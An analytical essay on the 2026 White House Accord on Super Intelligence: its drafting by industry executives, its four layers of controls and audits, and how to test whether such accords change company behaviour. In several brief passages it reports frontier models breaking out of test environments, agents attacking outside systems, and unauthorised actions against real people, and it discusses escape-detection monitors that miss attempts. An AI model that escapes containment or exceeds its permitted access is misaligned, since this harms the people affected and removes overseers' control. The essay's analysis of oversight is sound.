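# AI safety accords drafted by companies and presented to governments: do they change what the companies do?

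## What an AI safety accord is and how its effect can be tested

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page statement of safety commitments at the White House. According to press accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted the statement and circulated it beforehand. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of AI safety failures.

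The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the latest in a series of AI safety accords that began in 2023. The question is whether a company that signs such an accord then takes stronger safety measures than it would have taken if the accord had not existed.

### The terms

An accord is a joint public statement of commitments by several companies, usually announced with a government. It has no legal force, so no agency can fine a signatory under it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that the 2026 accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

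A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, and it can matter a good deal who decides. In August 2026 the Trump administration and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary scheme under which the government may review a new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the scheme covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either the capabilities or the risks. Until someone defines them, a developer can argue that the scheme does not cover its model.

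A safety framework is a document in which a company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and lists the safeguards that each threshold triggers. For example, if a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the framework might require tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

An external auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company's controls work. Its independence depends on who chooses it, pays it and decides what it can see. The 2026 signatories promised to work with one, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

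### What an accord is not

A company's own safety policy, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first published in 2023, reads much like an accord. But one company writes such a policy and can rewrite it alone, while a signatory to an accord can ignore the joint text but cannot amend it by itself.

A voluntary code can also be written under a law. Developers can choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show the regulator that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and the Act still binds it. A law such as California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies without any signature. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties if they do not.

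The August review scheme resembles an accord in that it is voluntary and several companies agreed to it jointly, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objecting that a rulebook only the companies have read does not work. That objection is decisive here because outsiders cannot check whether a promise was kept without knowing its wording.

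### The main accords since 2023

Four of the five accords below deal with the safety or misuse of AI systems. The other, India's February 2026 commitments, is in the table because of its form. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments at the opening of the India AI Impact Summit. The list of signatories comes from a summary by a consultancy, The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, and may not be complete.

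| Date | Accord | Companies | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more that September and Apple in July 2024 | Testing before release, security of model weights, labels for AI-made content |
| 16 February 2024 | Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (Munich) | 20 at launch, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X | Finding and countering deceptive AI-made audio, images and video in elections |
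| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 at launch, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung and xAI | Publishing a safety framework for severe risks |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; from India BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket | Statistics on how people use AI; testing in under-represented languages |
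| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, external audit, board oversight |

The New Delhi signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on real-world use and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures that developers have neglected, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The declaration in that title is a separate text, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted and which imposes no commitments on companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that the official outcome included none of the dangers delegates had discussed in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India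 AI Impact Summit* (2026) likewise found a shift away from safety as the organising idea and towards adoption and development. Tests in more languages may well reveal faults that English tests miss, but the signatories' promises have little bearing on whether accords make frontier models safer.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in every row. This makes it harder to learn what signing does, because there is no recent period when any of these four developers was not signing accords.

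### Four questions about effect

People who argue over whether an accord "worked" are often answering different questions. There are at least four:

1. Did the company carry out the measure it promised?
2. Did it do so because of the accord?
3. Did the measure reduce risk?
4. Did the accord displace something stronger?

Answering yes to one of these questions does very little to answer the next. The first is the easiest to check, but even that can take time. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the White House did not set deadlines for the September accord until 3 December 2026. The earliest deadline was 31 December 2026 and the rest were 31 January 2027, so on 4 December 2026 nobody could yet say that a signatory had met or missed one.

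The second question is the harder one. The news agency AP noted in its report of the signing that the companies had already taken, in some form, or promised some of the actions in the White House accord. AP also reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. A count of signatories' safety measures that autumn would include this halt, even though it came a day before the signing. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI had found a problem with the model, though it could conceivably have acted with the meeting in mind. There were also other pressures in those months, including the August review scheme and the publicity around models that had broken into outside systems.

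On the third question, a company may hire an auditor who looks for the wrong fault, or who finds the right one and is ignored. Accident counts are also hard to interpret. In 2026, three of the signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company that monitors its models more closely will find and disclose more such cases, so a rising count could mean worse models or better monitoring. It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations in its July 2026 evaluations. According to Nolan, the institute explained that these arose from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents.

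The fourth question is what governments do. Basu reports that after the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that the job was done. A bipartisan bill in Congress at the time, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the accord by putting oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. If legislators come to share Sacks's view and drop the bill, the public could end up with less protection than if nobody had signed, even if every signatory keeps every promise. If they share Amodei's view, they may use the accord as a first draft of the law, a possibility the signatories left open.

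### Baseline, counterfactual, additionality, selection

Four terms help to keep the second question straight, and a made-up case shows how they differ. Suppose that twelve companies build frontier models. Six of them sign an accord in which they promise to hire an external auditor, and six do not sign. The number of companies with an auditor then changes like this:

| | On the day of signing | One year later |
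|---|---|---|
| Six signers | 3 | 5 |
| Six non-signers | 1 | 2 |

A reporter who checks the promises will find that five of the six signers, or 83%, have kept theirs. But three of those five already had an auditor when they signed. A company's baseline is what it already did, or was already bound to do, on the day it signed. Subtracting the baseline leaves a gain of two companies.

The counterfactual is what the signers would have done later had there been no accord. Additionality is the difference between what they did and that counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so it takes an estimate, and the non-signers supply one. Their number rose by one without any promise, perhaps because insurers had begun to ask for audits. If the signers would have followed the same trend, additionality is

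(5 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 1 company.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It depends on the assumption that, without the accord, the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

Selection is the main reason to doubt that assumption. Companies choose whether to sign, and they can easily promise what they already plan to do. If both signers that hired an auditor during the year had approved the budget months before anybody drafted the accord, the counterfactual would be five and additionality would be zero, even though the figures in the table would be the same.

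The error can also go in the other direction. The non-signer may have hired its auditor because customers had come to expect what the signers had promised. In that case the accord caused this hire too, so there is no outside trend to subtract and the effect is three companies. If the accord prevented a law that would have required an auditor at all twelve companies, then five fewer companies have one than would have without the accord. The same table is compatible with an effect anywhere from minus five to plus three. Only evidence from outside the table (budgets, internal plans, the fate of bills) can narrow the range.

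The companies that did not sign the White House accord make a poor comparison group. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* listed attendees who did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su and two Palantir executives. AMD mainly designs chips and Palantir mainly sells data software, so neither has much of a frontier model to audit. Microsoft and Amazon do train large models, but both signed the other four accords in the table above, so any effect those had is already part of how the two companies behave.

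The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced the accord's text, in which the signatories call the controls critical and commit to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies", meaning required by law. But a company that sincerely thinks a control is critical has reason to adopt it even without an accord. The more we believe the signatories' statement, the less we should expect signing to have changed what the companies do.

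### What each kind of evidence can settle

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the four questions, and some are much more useful than others. Drafting accounts can show who chose the words and whose interests they suited, but not how the companies behaved afterwards. A close reading of the text can establish whether a promise is precise enough to be broken, but not whether anyone has broken it. Economic models of motive are used to predict when a firm gains by offering a voluntary measure to head off a stricter rule, and the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about what firms and legislators want.

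Scorecards, in which researchers grade each company against a list of promises, usually show only whether the companies kept those promises. A before-and-after comparison also accounts for what companies were already doing, but it cannot by itself separate the accord's effect from that of other events in the same period. Legislative history can show whether lawmakers copied an accord into a bill or cited it as a reason to wait, but not what they would have done without it. In older industries with voluntary programmes, researchers have measured outcomes such as pollution or injuries across many members and non-members. These studies come closest to testing both whether a programme changed what members did beyond what they would have done anyway and whether it reduced risk, but it is a matter of judgement whether results from chemical plants apply to half a dozen AI developers.

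## Who wrote the accords

The people who propose an accord's text, those who bargain over it and those who announce it are often different, and the politician who makes the announcement may have written none of the text.

### The accords of 2023 and 2024

The White House took the lead in 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May, and President Joe Biden's staff then negotiated a list of voluntary commitments with seven companies. Biden announced them on 21 July, and the White House published them under a title that credited his administration with securing them. Who proposed each commitment is less clear. Several of the companies already did some of what they promised, such as having outsiders attack a model before release to find its faults, so the companies may well have offered those commitments themselves.

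The companies wrote the Munich accord of February 2024 themselves. Twenty technology companies presented it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials, and no government signed it.

Three months later the governments of the UK and South Korea, joint hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. British officials had been working towards something similar since the autumn of 2023, when they asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a first summit at Bletchley Park. Officials ran the process, but the main promise in the Seoul text, to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tie safeguards to them, came at least partly from the industry. It followed a design that Anthropic had published as its own policy in September 2023.

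An Indian minister announced the New Delhi commitments, but that does not settle who wrote them.

An executive drafted the September 2026 accord, as at Munich, and a president announced it, as in 2023. Reporters have written far more about how this accord came about than about the origins of the earlier ones, so it provides most of the available evidence on drafting.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

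The White House accord came after a summer of argument about a more demanding scheme. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". He wanted the United States to set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members under a federal agency's supervision.

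According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the AI developers would fund the new body and Washington would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes the proposed review. Developers would share "Frontier-class" models, meaning those that passed certain capability thresholds, with the standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it tried to bypass its own safeguards, and would update these tests every quarter. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years, proposes Frontier AI Standards* adds that the body would encourage developers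 to publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and to help fix faults found after release.

All of this would be voluntary at first. Hassabis wanted passing the tests to become a requirement for deployment in the US market once they had proved effective. The rule would cover foreign and open models, though TechCentral points out that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Non-frontier models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

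This second stage is the main difference between Hassabis's plan and an accord. A developer that joined the voluntary reviews would help build and test a licensing system that could later keep its own products off the market.

The comparison with FINRA is loose. Hassabis borrowed its funding model and its place under a public agency, but the main job he had in mind was testing products before release. FINRA, as Mint noted, does little vetting of particular investment products before they go on sale.

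Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials before he published his essay. Other technology executives replied within a day, TechCentral reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called the essay important, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signalled support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had responded to the push for an AI regulator in June with a joke about its name. He now called the plan "a good starting point for discussions".

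Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted stronger oversight, and had argued in a June essay for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

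Some critics thought even this was too little. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several of their replies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, complained that Hassabis wanted a body to find out whether models are dangerous but had no plan for what to do once they are. I think this is a bit unfair, because in the compulsory stage a model that failed could not be deployed in the US.

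 But a failed model would still exist inside the company, which could go on using it there.

### Trump's call with Zuckerberg

In mid-August, administration officials presented a FINRA-style framework to Trump and to leading companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. The information about the call comes from a Politico story, which Mint carried in an agency summary. Politico's sources gave two accounts of the call.

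A senior White House official familiar with the exchange said that Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed the idea. Another person, who had been briefed on the call, said that Zuckerberg did not ask the president to reverse course, but urged him to make sure that anyone appointed to the body shared Trump's light-touch view of regulation.

In the first account, Zuckerberg was trying to stop the regulator, while in the second he was prepared to see it created if the right people ran it. Both accounts could be true, since he could have said he disliked the plan and then asked for friendly appointments in case it went ahead. But Politico's sources were unnamed, and Mint's summary does not indicate that either of them was on the call. The official's account also fits better with Zuckerberg's public writing at the time. Mint reports that in an essay that August, he warned that rules holding a model back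 for even a month would put America's lead over China at considerably greater risk. Hassabis had proposed a review of up to 30 days.

Trump initiated the call, but Meta had worked hard to become a company that a president would call. *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, describes a year of persistent lobbying by Dina Powell McCormick, a Meta executive who had been Trump's deputy national security adviser in his first term.

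A looser scheme was also on the table. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, drawing on the same Politico story, attributes it to the investor David Sacks, Trump's adviser. Sacks proposed a voluntary arrangement modelled on the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, which is best known to the public for its film ratings. Musk supported this version. The plans differed mainly in who would do the checking and whether the checker could stop a release:

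| Plan | Who would check | Power to stop a release | Reported supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the FAA | A federal agency | Yes, by statute | Amodei |
| Body like FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first, later yes | Hassabis, Altman, Nadella; Musk in July |
| Association like the Motion Picture Association | A voluntary industry group | None | Sacks, Musk |
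| White House accord | Each company, with an external auditor | None | The six signatories |

The administration ended up with the plan in the bottom row. Reporting from September shows roughly how the FINRA-style body was dropped.

### How the FINRA-style body stalled

By mid-September the administration had stopped developing the proposal. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had separately spoken to Trump against it.

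They mainly objected that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also worried about who would be appointed to it, according to the South Korean daily 세계일보's *‘AI 규제’ 막은 빅테크 3인방…젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득*. That second worry supports the milder account of the August telephone call, in which Zuckerberg talked about appointments, but the Journal's story as a whole supports the blunter account.

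The objection about power is serious. The leading laboratories have the most staff who know how to test frontier models, and a body they paid for could easily end up writing tests that suited them. Hassabis's independent majority on the board was meant to guard against this, but somebody would still have had to choose the independent members. The three objectors also had their own interests. Meta and xAI compete with the laboratories they were complaining about, and Nvidia sells chips to developers that want to move fast.

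The president was hearing from others too. 세계일보 reports that the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross pressed for more oversight, while Sacks kept arguing for as little as possible. Many people in the industry also backed the FINRA-style plan. *AI巨頭警示掀波 科技CEO白宮展團結背後暗交鋒*, in the US-based Chinese-language 世界新聞網, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on it over the summer. So three of the six companies that later signed the accord had supported a stronger plan, and the heads of the other three had argued against it.

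The Journal's sources thought the three executives' calls caused the plan to fail, and the order of events is consistent with that. But Trump had his own doubts about regulating AI, which Sacks had been encouraging, and he might have dropped the plan without hearing from any chief executive.

NDTV Profit reported that officials had told AI executives that it was proving difficult to put together an accord on regulation at the White House because chief executives kept contacting the president to object. So officials were already trying to get some kind of agreement before Zuckerberg produced his.

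### From the state dinner to a draft

On 24 September, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at Trump's state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to their conversation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With* (2026) summarises what happened. The two men discussed their concerns over AI regulation, and Zuckerberg then suggested to Huang that they put together principles the major AI companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives ahead of that meeting, a lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped get the companies to agree.

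The six rival companies reached agreement in five days, and it helped that the text was only about 300 words long. The Vietnamese news site 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, citing Business Insider, reports that Zuckerberg, Johnson and Huang stayed in touch after the dinner to finish it. It also reports that Huang canvassed Sundar Pichai of Google, Nadella, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

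Huang was a good choice for this job because most of these companies buy his chips and he had the president's confidence. Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, another Wall Street Journal article, says that Trump used to call Huang at night about major policy decisions. Late in 2025, Huang told a small group in the Oval Office that Trump needed to act against a patchwork of state AI laws. Shortly afterwards, Trump signed an executive order attacking states that enacted them. If Huang told an executive that a text was acceptable, the executive could reasonably guess that Trump would accept it too.

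Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, describes the sourcing for this account. Gold relied on one source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed the story. Later the same day, Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch.

The case is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because most of them retell reports from Semafor (Gold's outlet), Politico, Business Insider or the Journal. The same person could easily have spoken to more than one of the four. Unnamed sources also have reasons to name Zuckerberg as the author, since people friendly to Meta would want him to get the credit and its critics would want him to get the blame.

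Zuckerberg was more modest in public. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, paraphrase him as saying on the day of the signing that the leaders had drafted a list of principles. This is the best-sourced statement about the drafting, since he made it openly and was in a position to know. It supports the claim that the industry wrote the text, but it credits the leaders as a group and doesn't mention the officials.

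Meta declined to comment to Politico, but that is weak evidence about whether the story was accurate. Even if it was, Meta had reason to keep quiet, since its rivals might be less keen on an accord that everyone saw as Meta's.

Company executives very likely wrote the first draft, and Zuckerberg likely led the work. There is also fairly good evidence that Huang helped gather support. The officials' part is much less certain, because the evidence for it comes from two unnamed people and "helped to shape" could mean anything from correcting punctuation to removing a commitment.

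Johnson's part is also unclear. In Gold's account, the idea came out of Johnson's conversation with Zuckerberg, while Business Insider reports that Zuckerberg raised it and Johnson listened. If Johnson suggested it, the accord began with a politician who has a large say over which bills reach a vote in the House, rather than with Zuckerberg, an executive who had spent August arguing against a regulator.

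The FINRA-style plan had stalled by mid-September, at least a week before the dinner, so the accord cannot have stopped it. The accord may still have made the plan harder to revive.

### The lunch on 29 September

About two dozen chief executives ate with Trump in the East Room. Their differences were already public. Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* reports that Amodei had called for slower development and independent evaluation, and that Altman had supported him. Altman also wanted a federal framework of consistent safety requirements for frontier developers. Zuckerberg thought each laboratory should set its own pace, and Huang had said earlier that month that the country needed no new laws or regulations.

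The fullest description of the day is the Journal's, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026). Zuckerberg had been talking frequently with Trump and others in the administration, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees an important government AI-testing unit. When Amodei raised his safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg replied that the best way to deal with them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. Trump and Johnson then got the companies to agree.

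After lunch, a smaller group of executives, White House aides and advisers moved to the Roosevelt Room to settle the final wording. So the companies agreed to the accord before its wording was final, and officials were present when it was finished. This gives some support to the two Politico sources who said that the administration contributed to the text.

Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, cautions that her outlet had not independently verified the Journal's account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, remembered the mood differently. He called it one of the most constructive and collegial industry meetings he had ever seen, according to *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. Clayton was then the candidate to become Trump's AI tsar, so he had good reason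 to speak well of the meeting. But a friendly meeting could still have included a pointed question to Amodei.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI argued for that day. Altman had supported both the FINRA-style body and Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Brockman attended the lunch in his place.

Amodei may have signed a text that fell far short of the agency he had proposed in June because he valued cooperation more than the wording. According to 凤凰网, he told reporters that the industry and the government could win safely if they worked together. Anthropic also had to repair its relationship with the government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to lift limits on military use of its models, according to Zaobao's *AI界领袖私下质疑阿莫代伊对AI风险警告过于极端*. Amodei and Trump had first met in person only two days before the lunch, over dinner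 at the White House, and refusing to sign in front of the president and two dozen of his peers would have damaged relations further. These motives are inferred, and Amodei may simply have thought that a weak accord was better than none.

### Those who came and did not sign

Some companies represented at the lunch did not sign, most prominently Microsoft and Amazon. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all* also lists Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom among the guests.

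Microsoft's missing signature is hard to interpret. A limit to companies that build frontier models would not explain it, because Microsoft trains large models of its own, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, signed. Microsoft was not overlooked either, if Business Insider is right that Huang canvassed Nadella. Nadella had praised Hassabis's plan in July, so he may have found the accord too weak. He may equally have found it too strong, or wanted his lawyers to have more than five days to review it.

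The list of companies does not seem to have grown since. The same six companies attended the signatories' meeting with officials on 3 December, with SpaceX in place of xAI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What a go-between can do

An executive who circulates a draft, or a politician who brings rivals together, can influence the result in at least three ways without the power to give anyone orders.

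The first is to set the agenda. Once there is a draft, people mostly discuss what is in it. Before the lunch, the executives had a page about internal controls and audits. They could ask for changes or refuse to sign, but anyone who preferred a standards body would have had to reopen an argument that Trump had already settled. The reporting supports the claim that Zuckerberg supplied the page. The claim that it narrowed the discussion is an inference, and it may overstate his influence, since the stronger option had stalled before he began to write.

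A go-between also decides whom to consult. The accounts name the executives Huang spoke to, and everyone they name as having handled the text is an executive or a politician. The companies' safety staff and lawyers probably read it too, but the accounts mention no outside researchers, who might have asked for a testing method or a deadline.

The third is to find wording that the least willing party will accept. Suppose one company will accept only internal checks, a second will also accept an auditor it chooses itself, and a third would accept a government inspector. A text that all three sign can require only internal checks. The go-between can get a stronger text by leaving out the first company, but that text will bind fewer companies.

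Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that he cared more about getting many signatories than about a demanding text. The accord's content also fits this reading. Amodei wanted outside evaluation and, according to an NDTV Profit headline that month, Zuckerberg preferred evaluators to a slowdown. The accord included external auditors. It did not slow development or create a regulator with power over releases, the two measures on which the men disagreed.

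But this explanation may be too simple. The same overlap would have appeared if Amodei had written the first draft and Zuckerberg had crossed out what he disliked. The signatories also acknowledged that government regulation may be needed in future. It would be odd for Zuckerberg or Huang to have volunteered this, and it could have been a concession to Anthropic or OpenAI. Finding out would require comparing the draft Zuckerberg circulated with the text that came out of the Roosevelt Room.

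## What the 2026 White House accord says and leaves open

The six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump prefers that name. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* reproduces the whole text but changes "Super" to "Artificial" in the title. The long extracts in The Western Journal match his copy.

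The signatories first state what they believe, then list four "layers of controls and audits", and end by promising to meet regularly and commenting on future law.

### Whom the accord covers

The statement of belief concerns "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but the signatories do not define a frontier model. The August review scheme did not define the term either. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard. A definition of AI in general would not establish which of a company's models are at the frontier.

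The phrase "training and deploying" is also vague. A company could train a powerful model, use it only inside its own laboratory and argue that it had not deployed the model. That would be a strained reading, since the first layer also applies during training, but nobody has the job of ruling on it.

The six signatories commit themselves to the four layers, writing in the accord's last sentence that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor therefore could not fairly claim that it had only offered an opinion. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, treated the layers as recommendations. The signatories do write that they "believe each company should implement" the layers, but that sentence is about the whole industry, including companies that did not sign.

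### The four layers

The layers resemble those a listed company uses to check its accounts. Managers run financial controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a board committee receives the reports. The AI companies borrowed this structure without the common published standards that financial auditors follow or an audit opinion that shareholders can read.

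**Internal controls.** Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The signatories name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and the words "areas like" leave the list open. Each company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

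These two duties differ in strength. A company can fulfil the duty to monitor whatever it finds and whether or not it responds. If it found that its new model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it is unclear whether the accord would oblige it to do anything, because the 2026 signatories set no threshold for such dangers. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies had promised to set thresholds and tie safeguards to them. The duty on hacking is probably the most demanding promise in the accord, because it concerns a result. On a literal reading, a developer fails this duty if its model breaks into an outside system without the developer intending it, however careful the developer was.

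Each company is to "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed. The signatories do not specify the team's powers. The wording would cover a team that can halt a release or one that can only write memos to the head of research. The fourth layer distinguishes the teams that operate the controls from the internal auditors, so the drafters seem to have wanted different people to do the two jobs.

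The phrase "operating as intended" sets a weak standard because the company decides what the control is intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and it does, the monitor is operating as intended even though it misses the other 40%. A checker can confirm that a control meets its design without assessing whether the design is good enough.

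The **external auditor or evaluator** also has to determine whether the controls are operating as intended. An auditor typically examines procedures and records, while an evaluator tests the model itself, and a company may choose either. The signatories call this outside body "independent" but don't exclude, for example, a firm that earns most of its income from the company it audits.

An independent committee of the board of directors is to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and make sure the company fixes what they find. This is useful because directors who have received a written warning cannot later claim they didn't know. But a committee can exist and still have no effect. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI already had this kind of committee before its agents attacked outside systems, and he thinks the committee either wasn't informed or failed to act.

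### The promise to meet and the sentence about law

The companies will also "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They could use these meetings to settle much of what the four layers leave open, such as how an auditor should test a monitor. They do not promise to finish any standard by a set date, publish it or follow it.

Mowshowitz thinks this clause matters more than the four layers. Competitors that meet to agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and he regards the clause as close to an antitrust waiver in practice. The administration would find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings that the president had endorsed in writing. He accepts that the clause is not a formal waiver and that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or others could still sue.

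Mowshowitz's argument is plausible, but the effect may be small. Before the signing, he thought antitrust was not a major risk in practice, and removing a small risk should not change much. The clause would matter more if company lawyers had taken the risk more seriously than he did. It covers talks about safety standards but does not mention agreements to slow development, which would be legally riskier.

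The signatories write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they do not promise to support a bill. A signatory could therefore lobby against one without violating the accord. "These steps" refers to the accord's four layers, which do not include a regulator with the power to stop a release.

### What the text settles

For each promise, a reader can ask who acts, by when, to what standard, who sees the result and what follows a failure. The September text gives these answers:

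| Promise | Who acts | By when | Standard | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company | No date | Monitor named risks; no unintended hacking | Board committee | Company fixes it "promptly" |
| Internal team | A team inside the company | No date | Controls work "as intended" | Board committee | Team makes sure of a fix |
| External auditor | An outside auditor or evaluator | No date | Controls work "as intended" | Board committee | Board committee makes sure of a fix |
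| Board committee | Independent directors | No date | None | No answer | No answer |
| Regular meetings | The participating companies | "Regularly" | None | No answer | No answer |

Only the first column has a full set of answers, but its wording leaves unclear who picks the auditor. NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out the same gap and the lack of any penalty or enforcement mechanism.

The column on who sees the result is the most worrying for an outsider. The signatories claim the four steps will give "the public confidence" in the technology, but every report they mention goes no further than the board. The public would have to take the company's word that an audit took place and went well.

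### Two audits that both comply

A made-up example shows how much room this leaves. Companies A and B each run the monitor described above, which should catch 60% of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. Because of a fault, it catches only 45% at both companies.

Company A gives its auditor full access to the model, the monitor and the logs for three months. The auditor stages 1,000 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 450. The auditor reports this figure to the board committee and publishes it. Company A then repairs the monitor.

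Company B pays a consultancy for a two-day review. The consultants read the company's procedures, interview two engineers and confirm that the monitor is on and that its alerts reach the right staff. They send the board committee a private letter that reports no problems, and the fault remains.

Both companies have partnered with an independent external auditor, the auditor has assessed the controls, and the board committee has received a report. A critic could object that nobody can properly assess a company's controls in two days. This is a fair reading of the clause, but the accord appoints no one to uphold it.

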